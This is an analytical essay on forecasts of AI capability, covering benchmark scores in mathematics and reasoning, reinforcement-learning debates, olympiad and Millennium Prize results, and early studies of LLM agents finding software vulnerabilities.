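### An outside forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score

A month before GPT-4's release, Stephen McAleese, who had no inside information, published a forecast that it would score 79.4% on MMLU. The best published result at the time was 75.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

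McAleese had estimated how much computing power OpenAI would use, calculated the loss that a scaling law implied, and converted the loss into a score with a straight line fitted to earlier models. He later noted that his figure was only 8.1% too low. That measure makes the error look small, since he had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about one and a half times the 13.6% it actually got wrong.

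Much of the error may have come from his assumptions about GPT-4. He assumed about a quarter of the computing power that the research group Epoch AI later estimated. He also could not have known that GPT-3.5 had already reached 70.0%, because OpenAI first published that score alongside GPT-4's. In addition, a small change in loss made a large difference to the predicted score. He later calculated that a score of 86.4% corresponded to a loss of about 1.85 per word, and he had forecast 1.87.

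OpenAI knew the computing power and the training method, so it could have made a better forecast of the same score, but it has not published one. McAleese's forecast was less accurate than the two in the technical report, but it was public before the result and concerned a score that people outside the company cared about.

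## Reasoning drawn out of existing models

Any forecast of a benchmark score, including OpenAI's for GPT-4 on HumanEval, assumes a particular way of prompting the model. In 2022 researchers found that a different prompt could multiply an already trained model's arithmetic scores. By early 2025 developers had achieved larger gains by training models further on problems whose answers a program could check. It is still unclear how much of the resulting ability the original models already had.

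### Asking for the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google changed the examples in a few-shot prompt. An ordinary example gave only a question and its answer, such as how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, with the answer 11. The team added the working: two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The prompt then asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when given the ordinary example, but when the example included the working, it wrote out its own steps and got the correct answer, 9.

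Eight such examples raised the score of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. That was slightly better than the 55% scored by a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and paired with a second model that checked its answers.

Researchers had thought that scale did not help much on reasoning tasks. Wei and colleagues cite DeepMind's work on Gopher, which found that larger models often improved little on reasoning when given ordinary prompts. Once the prompt showed the working, scores climbed steeply with size, so the earlier flat curves had partly reflected how the models were prompted. The method only helped models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical working and often did worse than with ordinary prompts.

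The team also checked whether the models were using the steps. Scores stayed about the same as with ordinary prompts when the prompt had a model write a row of dots before its answer or give its reasoning after the answer. The researchers then read the reasoning behind 50 correct answers from another Google model, LaMDA, and found it sound in 48. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had reasoning that was almost right, with a small mistake such as a calculation error or a missing step.

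In this case the developer made the discovery about its own model. A few months later, outsiders made a similar one about OpenAI's. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples and simply added "Let's think step by step" after the question. Most of the team were at the University of Tokyo and one was at Google. They tested text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI was already offering through its API. A second prompt then asked for the final answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

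| Task | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Saying whether a coin is still heads up after four people may have flipped it | 12.8 | 91.4 |
| SingleEq (easier arithmetic) | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

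The coin result exaggerates the effect. Guessing would score about 50%, so 12.8% suggests a problem with the test. When the team asked for the final answer in slightly different words, the model scored 53.8% without the added sentence and 87.8% with it. On StrategyQA, another test of everyday reasoning, the same change of wording removed the gain. The two large arithmetic gains appeared with both wordings.

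Kojima and colleagues point out that the Google team had not reported scores without examples, because researchers assumed that such hard tasks needed them. That assumption is a kind of recorded expectation, and it was too low. OpenAI's expectations are less clear, since its staff may have tried similar prompts without publishing the results. But a developer who took 10.4% as the model's ability on word problems would have underestimated it by a factor of four, an error that adding one sentence to the prompt would have revealed.

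PaLM scored 12.5% on GSM8K without examples and 43.0% with the added sentence. The score rose further, to 70.1%, when the researchers had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, with no further training.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning can train a model to work through problems carefully without being prompted to. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in much more detail four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek made the simplest model in that paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on example solutions.

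Training repeats the same few steps. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward, which in mathematics is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. (A smaller part of the scheme rewards the model for marking off its reasoning from its answer.) The training program then compares each answer with the group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

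where r is the reward for that answer. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less so. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version.

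If all eight answers are wrong, each one's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can improve it.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a qualifying contest for the US mathematics olympiad. The base model got 15.6% right. After thousands of training steps, R1-Zero got 71.0%, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score to 86.7%. (A later version of the paper gives 77.9% for single answers.) The version of o1 that DeepSeek used for comparison scored 74.4%, or 83.3% when the most common answer was taken. R1-Zero was well behind o1 in programming contests, though, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

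DeepSeek described the way the model worked as unexpected. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to go back over its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples of this. It broke off partway through one algebra problem, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and started again. The researchers wrote that this was an aha moment for them too, and an example of how reinforcement learning can lead to "unexpected and sophisticated outcomes".

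DeepSeek's researchers did not describe the score as a surprise, and the paper gives no earlier forecast of it. The project aimed to find out whether reasoning could develop in this way, so they must have thought it possible. They later added that DeepSeek-V3-Base had read a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. The behaviour is less mysterious given that the model had probably seen plenty of written-out reasoning before the reinforcement learning began.

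OpenAI built o1 to reason at length. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced the model, reported that performance improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI presented this as a finding, not as a prediction it had made beforehand. Sequoia Capital's introduction to *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview with three of the researchers, similarly mentions "ah-ha moments" on the way to release and the discovery of strong scaling laws for thinking time. OpenAI had evidently chosen the direction on purpose and learned how well it worked along the way.

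ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, described o1 as applying "let's think step by step" both in training and in use. It also noted that o1 did only modestly on the puzzles, despite impressive results in mathematics and programming contests. Once OpenAI had measured its two trends, it had at least some reason to expect more from later models such as o3, whose mathematics scores attracted wide attention.

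### Whether the training adds ability

Three months after DeepSeek's paper, a group mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that this kind of training does not teach a model to solve new problems. It makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, based the argument on a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

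pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time will usually appear unable to do it if tested once. Over 100 independent attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, because 0.98^100 is about 0.13.

The measure can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model always solves 70% of the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while another has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first scores 70% and the second about 2%. The second overtakes the first at about 60 attempts and gets close to 100% by 256.

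Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models usually caught up and often went ahead. These are their results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, at different stages of training. Omni-MATH is much harder than the other test.

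| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The single-attempt scores rose a great deal, while the 256-attempt scores barely changed at first and then fell. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In one sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

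The evidence that training narrows what a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it adds little. Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently outperform trained ones on all benchmarks when the number of attempts is large, but their figures are more mixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, and on MATH500 all six versions slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts. The largest gap they single out in a base model's favor is about 9 percentage points, for a 32-billion-parameter model on another mathematics test.

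Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. The team read the models' working on the hardest AIME problems they had solved. Excluding one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The sample is small, but the programming results support the finding, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

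Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, could extend a small model's range. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. They ran no such comparison on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, or on whatever model OpenAI started from. They also left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

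### The replies

Some researchers answered in 2025 that the training had been too short or the tasks too familiar. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises their view that reinforcement learning can lead a model to really new solutions, given new kinds of problem and enough time. The survey also cites an opposing formal argument from the same year. If a base model never produces a correct answer, no algorithm of this family can make progress, for the same reason that the model learns nothing from eight wrong answers.

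*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests the question more directly. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method described above.) The researchers took problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retried them during training. The model solved a fair number of them, and the researchers regard this as new ability on problems the base model "cannot reach at all".

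That claim is stronger than the test supports. A model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and would then have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts without any training. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the team trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and the model's overall score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's. Training on easier problems could lower that score. On this account, the decline that Yue and colleagues saw came largely from continuing to train on problems the model could already do.

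*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that the curves cross because training moves probability from some problems to others, not because the base model sets an absolute ceiling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) goes further, claiming that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a suitable curriculum. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training changes which answers a model gives but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", suggests a position somewhere in between.

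The survey describes a rough consensus that the effect of training depends on the problem. If the base model sometimes solves a problem already, training mostly makes it succeed more often, but training may bring out new abilities on problems near the edge of what the model can do. This view fits the experiments on both sides, though it is hard to test without an agreed way to tell where that edge is.

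For a user, greater reliability may matter as much as new ability. Someone who asks a question once is far better off with a model that is right 28% of the time than with one that is right 10% of the time. The base model's 69% is useful only to someone who can pick the correct answer out of 256, which is feasible for a program with good tests but much harder for a medical question.

### What a developer could have learned from the base model

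Despite the dispute, a fairly simple test is still useful. Before any reinforcement learning, a developer can have the base model attempt a set of checkable problems a few hundred times each and count how many it solves at least once. Qwen2.5-7B would have scored 69% on Omni-MATH by this measure, rather than a discouraging 10%, which would have shown that the model had a lot of room to become more reliable.

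The test would have given the developer too high a forecast. After training, the model scored at most 28% on a single attempt, less than half the score the test suggested was possible. Yue and colleagues found a gap of more than 40 points with every algorithm they tried. The replies suggest that the test can also be too pessimistic about the hardest problems, because a few hundred failures do not rule out a small chance of success.

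DeepSeek could have learned a lot about DeepSeek-V3-Base in this way. The model's starting score of 15.6% on AIME could have meant that it always solved the same five problems, or that it solved every problem about one time in six. In the first case it would have been a poor candidate for training, while in the second it would have solved about 93% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. DeepSeek was already sampling 16 answers to each question to calculate the average score, so it had the data to tell these cases apart. Even 256 attempts at all 30 problems would have required only 7,680 answers, a small job for a company about to run thousands of training steps.

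Someone who read the attempts instead of just marking them might also have noticed beforehand the behaviour that surprised DeepSeek's researchers. In one solution that Yue and colleagues printed, the untrained Qwen model was counting the residents of a town and got a negative number. It wrote that this was impossible, started again, hit another contradiction, and reached the correct answer, 73, on its third approach.

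## Advanced mathematics: results earlier than expected

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a benchmark from his research group. The best model at the time correctly answered about 7% of its questions, which come from contests for strong American high-school students. Computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. By June 2022 the best model score had reached 50%. The forecasters had expected about 13% by then and, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, had considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely.

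The MATH paper also predicted slow progress. Accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, so the paper argued that substantial gains would take better algorithms, not just larger models. This was roughly right, but the better methods arrived within about a year and a half. Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50%, was a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical writing. It wrote out its working, generated many answers to each problem and chose the most common one. Google published these two techniques only after the forecasters had made their predictions.

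The forecast was wrong partly by chance, because Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the last day a result could count.

Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that the forecasters were more optimistic about MATH than he was, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even less progress. Planned Obsolescence looked for similar predictions by other machine-learning researchers and found none. Google doesn't seem to have published what it expected of Minerva either. The episode is good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress, weaker evidence that academic researchers did, and almost no evidence about whether Google did.

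Steinhardt did better the following year. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best MATH score in June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated it. The longer forecast from 2021 was far too low. The contestants had expected 52% by mid-2025, but the best score had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

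### o3's two scores on FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark of original problems. Each has an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number or a matrix. Most models solved around 2% of the problems. The next month OpenAI announced that o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, had solved more than 25%.

The test's creators had also expected less. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu's median forecast was a score of 25% at the end of 2025, so o3 was about a year ahead of his forecast. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said the next day that he was shocked. He expected o3 to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad for high-school students, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by an IMO silver medalist who worked at the European AI Office.

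OpenAI does not appear to have published a forecast of o3's score. After o1's results, the company's staff probably expected a higher score than outsiders did, but nobody outside the company can say how much higher.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 on FrontierMath, and it scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, pointed out that OpenAI had used a prerelease version in December and that FrontierMath had since changed in size. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference from OpenAI's December result, because on a few hundred problems it would shift a score by only about three percentage points.

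Computing time probably mattered too. OpenAI reported that a smaller model, o3-mini, solved 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it could use Python. When Epoch tested o3-mini with Epoch's own tools, the model solved 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better tools or more computation, and Glazer later said that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could.

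Both of o3's scores may therefore be accurate. OpenAI got the higher one from a prerelease model under its own conditions, and an outside tester got the lower one from the released product four months later. The choice of score also affects how far ahead of Besiroglu's forecast o3 appears to be. The December score beat his schedule by a year, while the 10% score in April was only modestly ahead of it, assuming a linear rise from 2% to 25% over 2025.

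### OpenAI's access to the problems

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still completing. For those, it would receive only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the arrangement.

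This does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. If researchers try several training methods and keep the one that scores best on a set of problems, the model's final score on those problems will tend to overstate its ability. A score on the 50 reserved problems would be better evidence, since OpenAI would not have had their solutions.

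### The argument that observers over-reacted

"Don't over-update on FrontierMath results" describes how its author was "really freaked out" by o3's 25% score on FrontierMath and later decided that reaction was a mistake. About two months after the announcement, o3-mini was publicly available, and its FrontierMath scores seemed close to o3's. Yet the author could not get it to solve a single recent olympiad problem. On a Hungarian school competition, it did somewhat worse than the author had in ninth grade.

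The essay's explanation is that FrontierMath requires answers, while the olympiad requires proofs. A problem with a short numerical answer can often be solved with a standard idea and careful calculation, which suits a language model, whereas a proof more often needs a new idea. The author had helped choose problems for competitions that required numerical answers and had found creative ones surprisingly hard to write. OpenAI's own figures gave some support to this explanation, as o3-mini had solved 28% of the hardest group of FrontierMath problems, barely below its 32% overall. If the groups required very different levels of skill, its score should have dropped more. The author suspected that a similar share of problems in every group was unexpectedly easy for a machine.

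That inference is weak, because in Epoch's own tests o3-mini did much better on the easiest group than on the others. The author had also used the ordinary chat window, with a few attempts per problem. Glazer replied that the model often used longer thinking time to catch its own mistakes.

The essay makes a good case that a FrontierMath score was a poor guide to how well a model wrote proofs. Glazer, who knew the problems as well as anyone, had tried to infer proof-writing ability from the scores and was wrong about at least o3-mini. He was less wrong about the timing, since seven months after announcing o3, OpenAI had a model that could win an olympiad gold medal.

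### Gold at the 2025 olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Like the students, the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and had two sessions of four and a half hours. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. OpenAI paid three former medallists to grade its proofs, while the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's, according to Willison.

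Noam Brown, one of the three people in OpenAI's core team, wrote that the company's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad "was a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that people at a leading developer usually know what the newest models can do months before anyone else, but that this result had come from very recent techniques. His post is one of the clearest statements by a developer, made close to the event, that a result had exceeded its own staff's expectations.

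The team gave more detail in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Alexander Wei, who led the work, recalled that Brown asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would win gold, and that he thought 2025 was really unlikely. About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet a colleague that the team would win gold. The colleague told him there was "really no chance" and would gladly have bet against it at odds that implied a probability below one third, but decided not to because betting against the team seemed bad for morale.

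Sheryl Hsu, the third member, said the mood had not been very optimistic even a month or two beforehand. She changed her mind after an internal test in which the model thought for hours instead of minutes. The extra time brought "surprising gains", she told Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), and once Wei had graded the answers, gold seemed achievable. Wei said that by the time of the contest, the team thought it had a strong chance but was not certain.

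These accounts are all recollections, and people who have just won have some reason to remember success as unlikely. But the accounts date from soon after the event, and OpenAI's staffing fits them. Three people worked on the final effort for about two months, building on other teams' work. If OpenAI had counted on gold, it would probably have assigned more people, or at least assigned them earlier.

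Brown said there had been a decent amount of scepticism among OpenAI's staff about Wei's training technique for tasks that are hard to verify, and that the scepticism continued after the first good results. Reinforcement learning had worked best on problems whose answers a program could check, and no simple program can mark a proof written in English. OpenAI has not described the technique in detail.

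### What forecasters had expected

Forecasters had been predicting an olympiad gold since at least 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and specialists gave that year. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recorded their disagreement about it in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Manifold also hosted a popular prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Shortly before the 2025 contest, an Epoch AI analyst published more specific odds in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025).

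| Date of forecast | Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI wins gold by 2025 | 2.3% |
| 2022 | Specialists | The same | 8.6% |
| 2022 | Christiano | The same | 8% |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky | The same | 16% |
| 12 July 2025 | Traders on Manifold | The same | 45% |
| July 2025 | Epoch AI | A language model solves three problems | 60% |
| July 2025 | Epoch AI | A language model solves problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | 5% |

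Forecasters in 2022 clearly thought it improbable that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. By the week of the 2025 contest, the prediction market put the chance slightly below 50%. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) states that gold was not expected, which is fair but could suggest a bigger surprise than the market prices did. Epoch's analyst also gave AlphaProof, Google's specialised system, a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result for it. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language. It solved three IMO problems in 2024, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Gold for AlphaProof would have counted as an AI winning gold, but it would have surprised people less than gold for a general language model did.

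The last row of the table came true. Both companies' models solved problem 3, to which Epoch had given at most a 5% chance.

### Whether the gold medal was news

Three weeks later, the same Epoch AI analyst argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the result revealed little about new abilities. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Problem 3 is usually one of the two hardest, but in 2025 Chen rated it only 25 on a scale where the hardest problems get 50. The models solved the five problems rated 25 or lower and missed the sixth, rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so few hard problems.

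Older systems had already solved problems at that level. Google announced in May 2025 that its Deep Think system had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 when it had four attempts and chose the best of many drafts each time. The analyst checked the new proofs for signs of creativity and found mostly competent, obvious steps. The models solved the first problem with paragraphs of algebra, though a person can see the key step in a picture.

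This explanation is persuasive about the kind of problem models could solve. It also partly excuses the 5% forecast, since the analyst had assumed problem 3 would be hard. As the analyst acknowledged, it does not explain the models' reliability. With a single submission, they wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap.

That kind of reliability makes a gold medal hard to forecast. Suppose that a model has the same chance of solving each of the five easier problems, that the results are independent, and that the sixth is out of reach. At 80% per problem, it wins gold 33% of the time, which is about the highest chance that Brown's colleague would allow. At 87% it wins gold half the time, and at 98% it does so 90% of the time. Members of a team could therefore know their model's skill quite well and still disagree widely about its chance of gold. The mix of problems adds more luck, since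 both companies would have missed gold if the fifth problem had been harder.

### Perfect scores and a saturated benchmark

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the next olympiad by the end of the year. Several systems got perfect scores in July. She gave only a 20% chance that an AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By mid-August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had confirmed the results.

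Cotra concluded in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the second prediction had been "beaten in spirit". Some readers disagreed because they doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. Of the five areas she had forecast, mathematics was furthest ahead of her predictions, while video generation and practical planning were roughly on schedule. Her January forecasts were about AI in general, not a model she was developing.

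AI models took a little longer to do well on FrontierMath than on the olympiad. OpenAI had commissioned still harder problems from Epoch, which launched them as Tier 4 in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first was on 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43 that Epoch published in June 2026 after finding errors across the benchmark. But corrections can't account for most of a rise of more than 90 points. OpenAI does not appear to have published a forecast for Tier 4 in those 14 months, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the company was surprised.

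### The Navier–Stokes claim

After the 2025 olympiad, an interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked OpenAI's team whether models would be solving Millennium Prize Problems a year later. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous problems. "I think those are still very far away," Wei replied. On 8 September 2026, about fourteen months after the olympiad, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved one of the problems.

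The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid that does not compress and has a density of 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and ν is the viscosity, a measure of the fluid's internal friction. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side gives the forces on it from pressure and friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof says that it can, and describes a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

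International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents, copies of an AI system working together, first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which leave out friction. After they succeeded, OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and they produced about 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

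Wei's remark is a fairly careful recorded expectation from a developer. He reasoned from how long people take to solve problems. Good students solve primary-school problems in a couple of seconds and olympiad problems in 90 minutes, while a research result takes about 1,500 hours and a Millennium problem has taken whole careers. Models had gone from primary-school to olympiad problems in about two years, a factor of 2,700 counting from two seconds. At that pace, they would not have solved a problem needing 150,000 hours of human thought until about mid-2028. Even an optimistic forecast based on Wei's figures would have put the solution almost two years too late.

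He was right about the question the interviewer asked, since a year later nobody had announced such a proof by a model. But fourteen months is not "very far away". If the proof stands, it came sooner than at least one of OpenAI's leading researchers on mathematics expected. The company's own expectations in the summer of 2026 are less clear. It published no forecast before it began on 1 September, though its decision to move from 100 agents to 10,000 suggests that by then it thought it had a real chance.

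Many mathematicians had been cautious for similar reasons. In a July 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Daniel Litt wrote that olympiad gold did not make it clear that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but said some or all of them might soon disappear.

Specialists in fluids were less surprised that somebody had solved Navier–Stokes. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, told NPR that everyone had agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). People had already done much of the work, so the comparison with whole careers of work gives the AI too much credit.

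OpenAI also had a more specific clue. It said it started after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem. Their work concerned the Euler equations with an outside force acting on the fluid, and OpenAI acknowledged that their result came first. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported rumours among mathematicians about where the proof had come from, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. Even if the agents used nobody else's work, knowing that a related problem had probably been solved is useful when deciding where to spend 88 hours of computing.

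### How far mathematicians have checked the proofs

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved on the day of the announcement. The Clay Institute had not yet accepted the proof, and OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. NPR reported that by 22 September mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct. The Lean version is a good reason for confidence, because a reader who trusts the checker only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem instead of following all 166 pages.

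The same mathematicians had learned very little from the proof. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field only after serious rewriting. Cotra's readers had made a similar complaint in August, that models had become better at finding proofs than at explaining them. OpenAI set up an independent group of mathematicians, including Hairer, to help review and present new results.

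On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the unreleased model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Many have formal proofs in Lean, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to check those others. OpenAI does not seem to have said beforehand how many results it expected the model to produce.

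## Finding software vulnerabilities: outside discoveries and Claude Mythos Preview

As in mathematics, outsiders can check many of the results in computer security. The people who maintain a program can usually reproduce a reported flaw. Between 2024 and 2026, language models went from exploiting published flaws in web software to finding new ones in some of the world's most heavily tested programs. Both developers and outsiders left dated records during this period.

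A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could take advantage of, and an exploit is a working attack that does so. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. They can issue a patch once they learn of it, but many computers keep running the old version for weeks or longer. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it take different skills, and a model can be much better at one than the other.

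### GPT-4 and published vulnerabilities

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) tested GPT-4, about a year after its release, on isolated copies of real software with 15 known vulnerabilities. The researchers wrote a 91-line program that let the model use a browser, a terminal and a few other tools, and they gave it the public description of each flaw. With five attempts per flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two widely used vulnerability scanners exploited none.

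Attempts succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 each on average, or $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues estimated the cost of a human expert at $25. GPT-4 probably wasn't relying on memory, because it exploited 9 of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended.

When the researchers withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15. It identified the right vulnerability in five cases but usually could not exploit it. The model therefore depended heavily on someone else finding the flaw first.

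OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 described an earlier version of the model than the one Fang and colleagues tested, which had training data up to November 2023. So their result is weak evidence that OpenAI misjudged the original GPT-4, but it shows how an assessment made at release can go out of date when the developer updates the model and outsiders attach new tools to it.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, disputed Fang and colleagues' conclusions and noted that the 15 vulnerabilities were mostly of familiar types, largely in web frameworks. The comparison with the scanners is also not very informative. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that scanners can't exploit flaws on their own, and that they couldn't run the scanners on several of the 15.

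### o3 and a new flaw in Linux

A year later, a rating matched an outside result more closely. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported that neither model reached the company's High threshold in cybersecurity, after tests that included some by an outside firm, Irregular. According to TechInformed, a model counts as High if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks.

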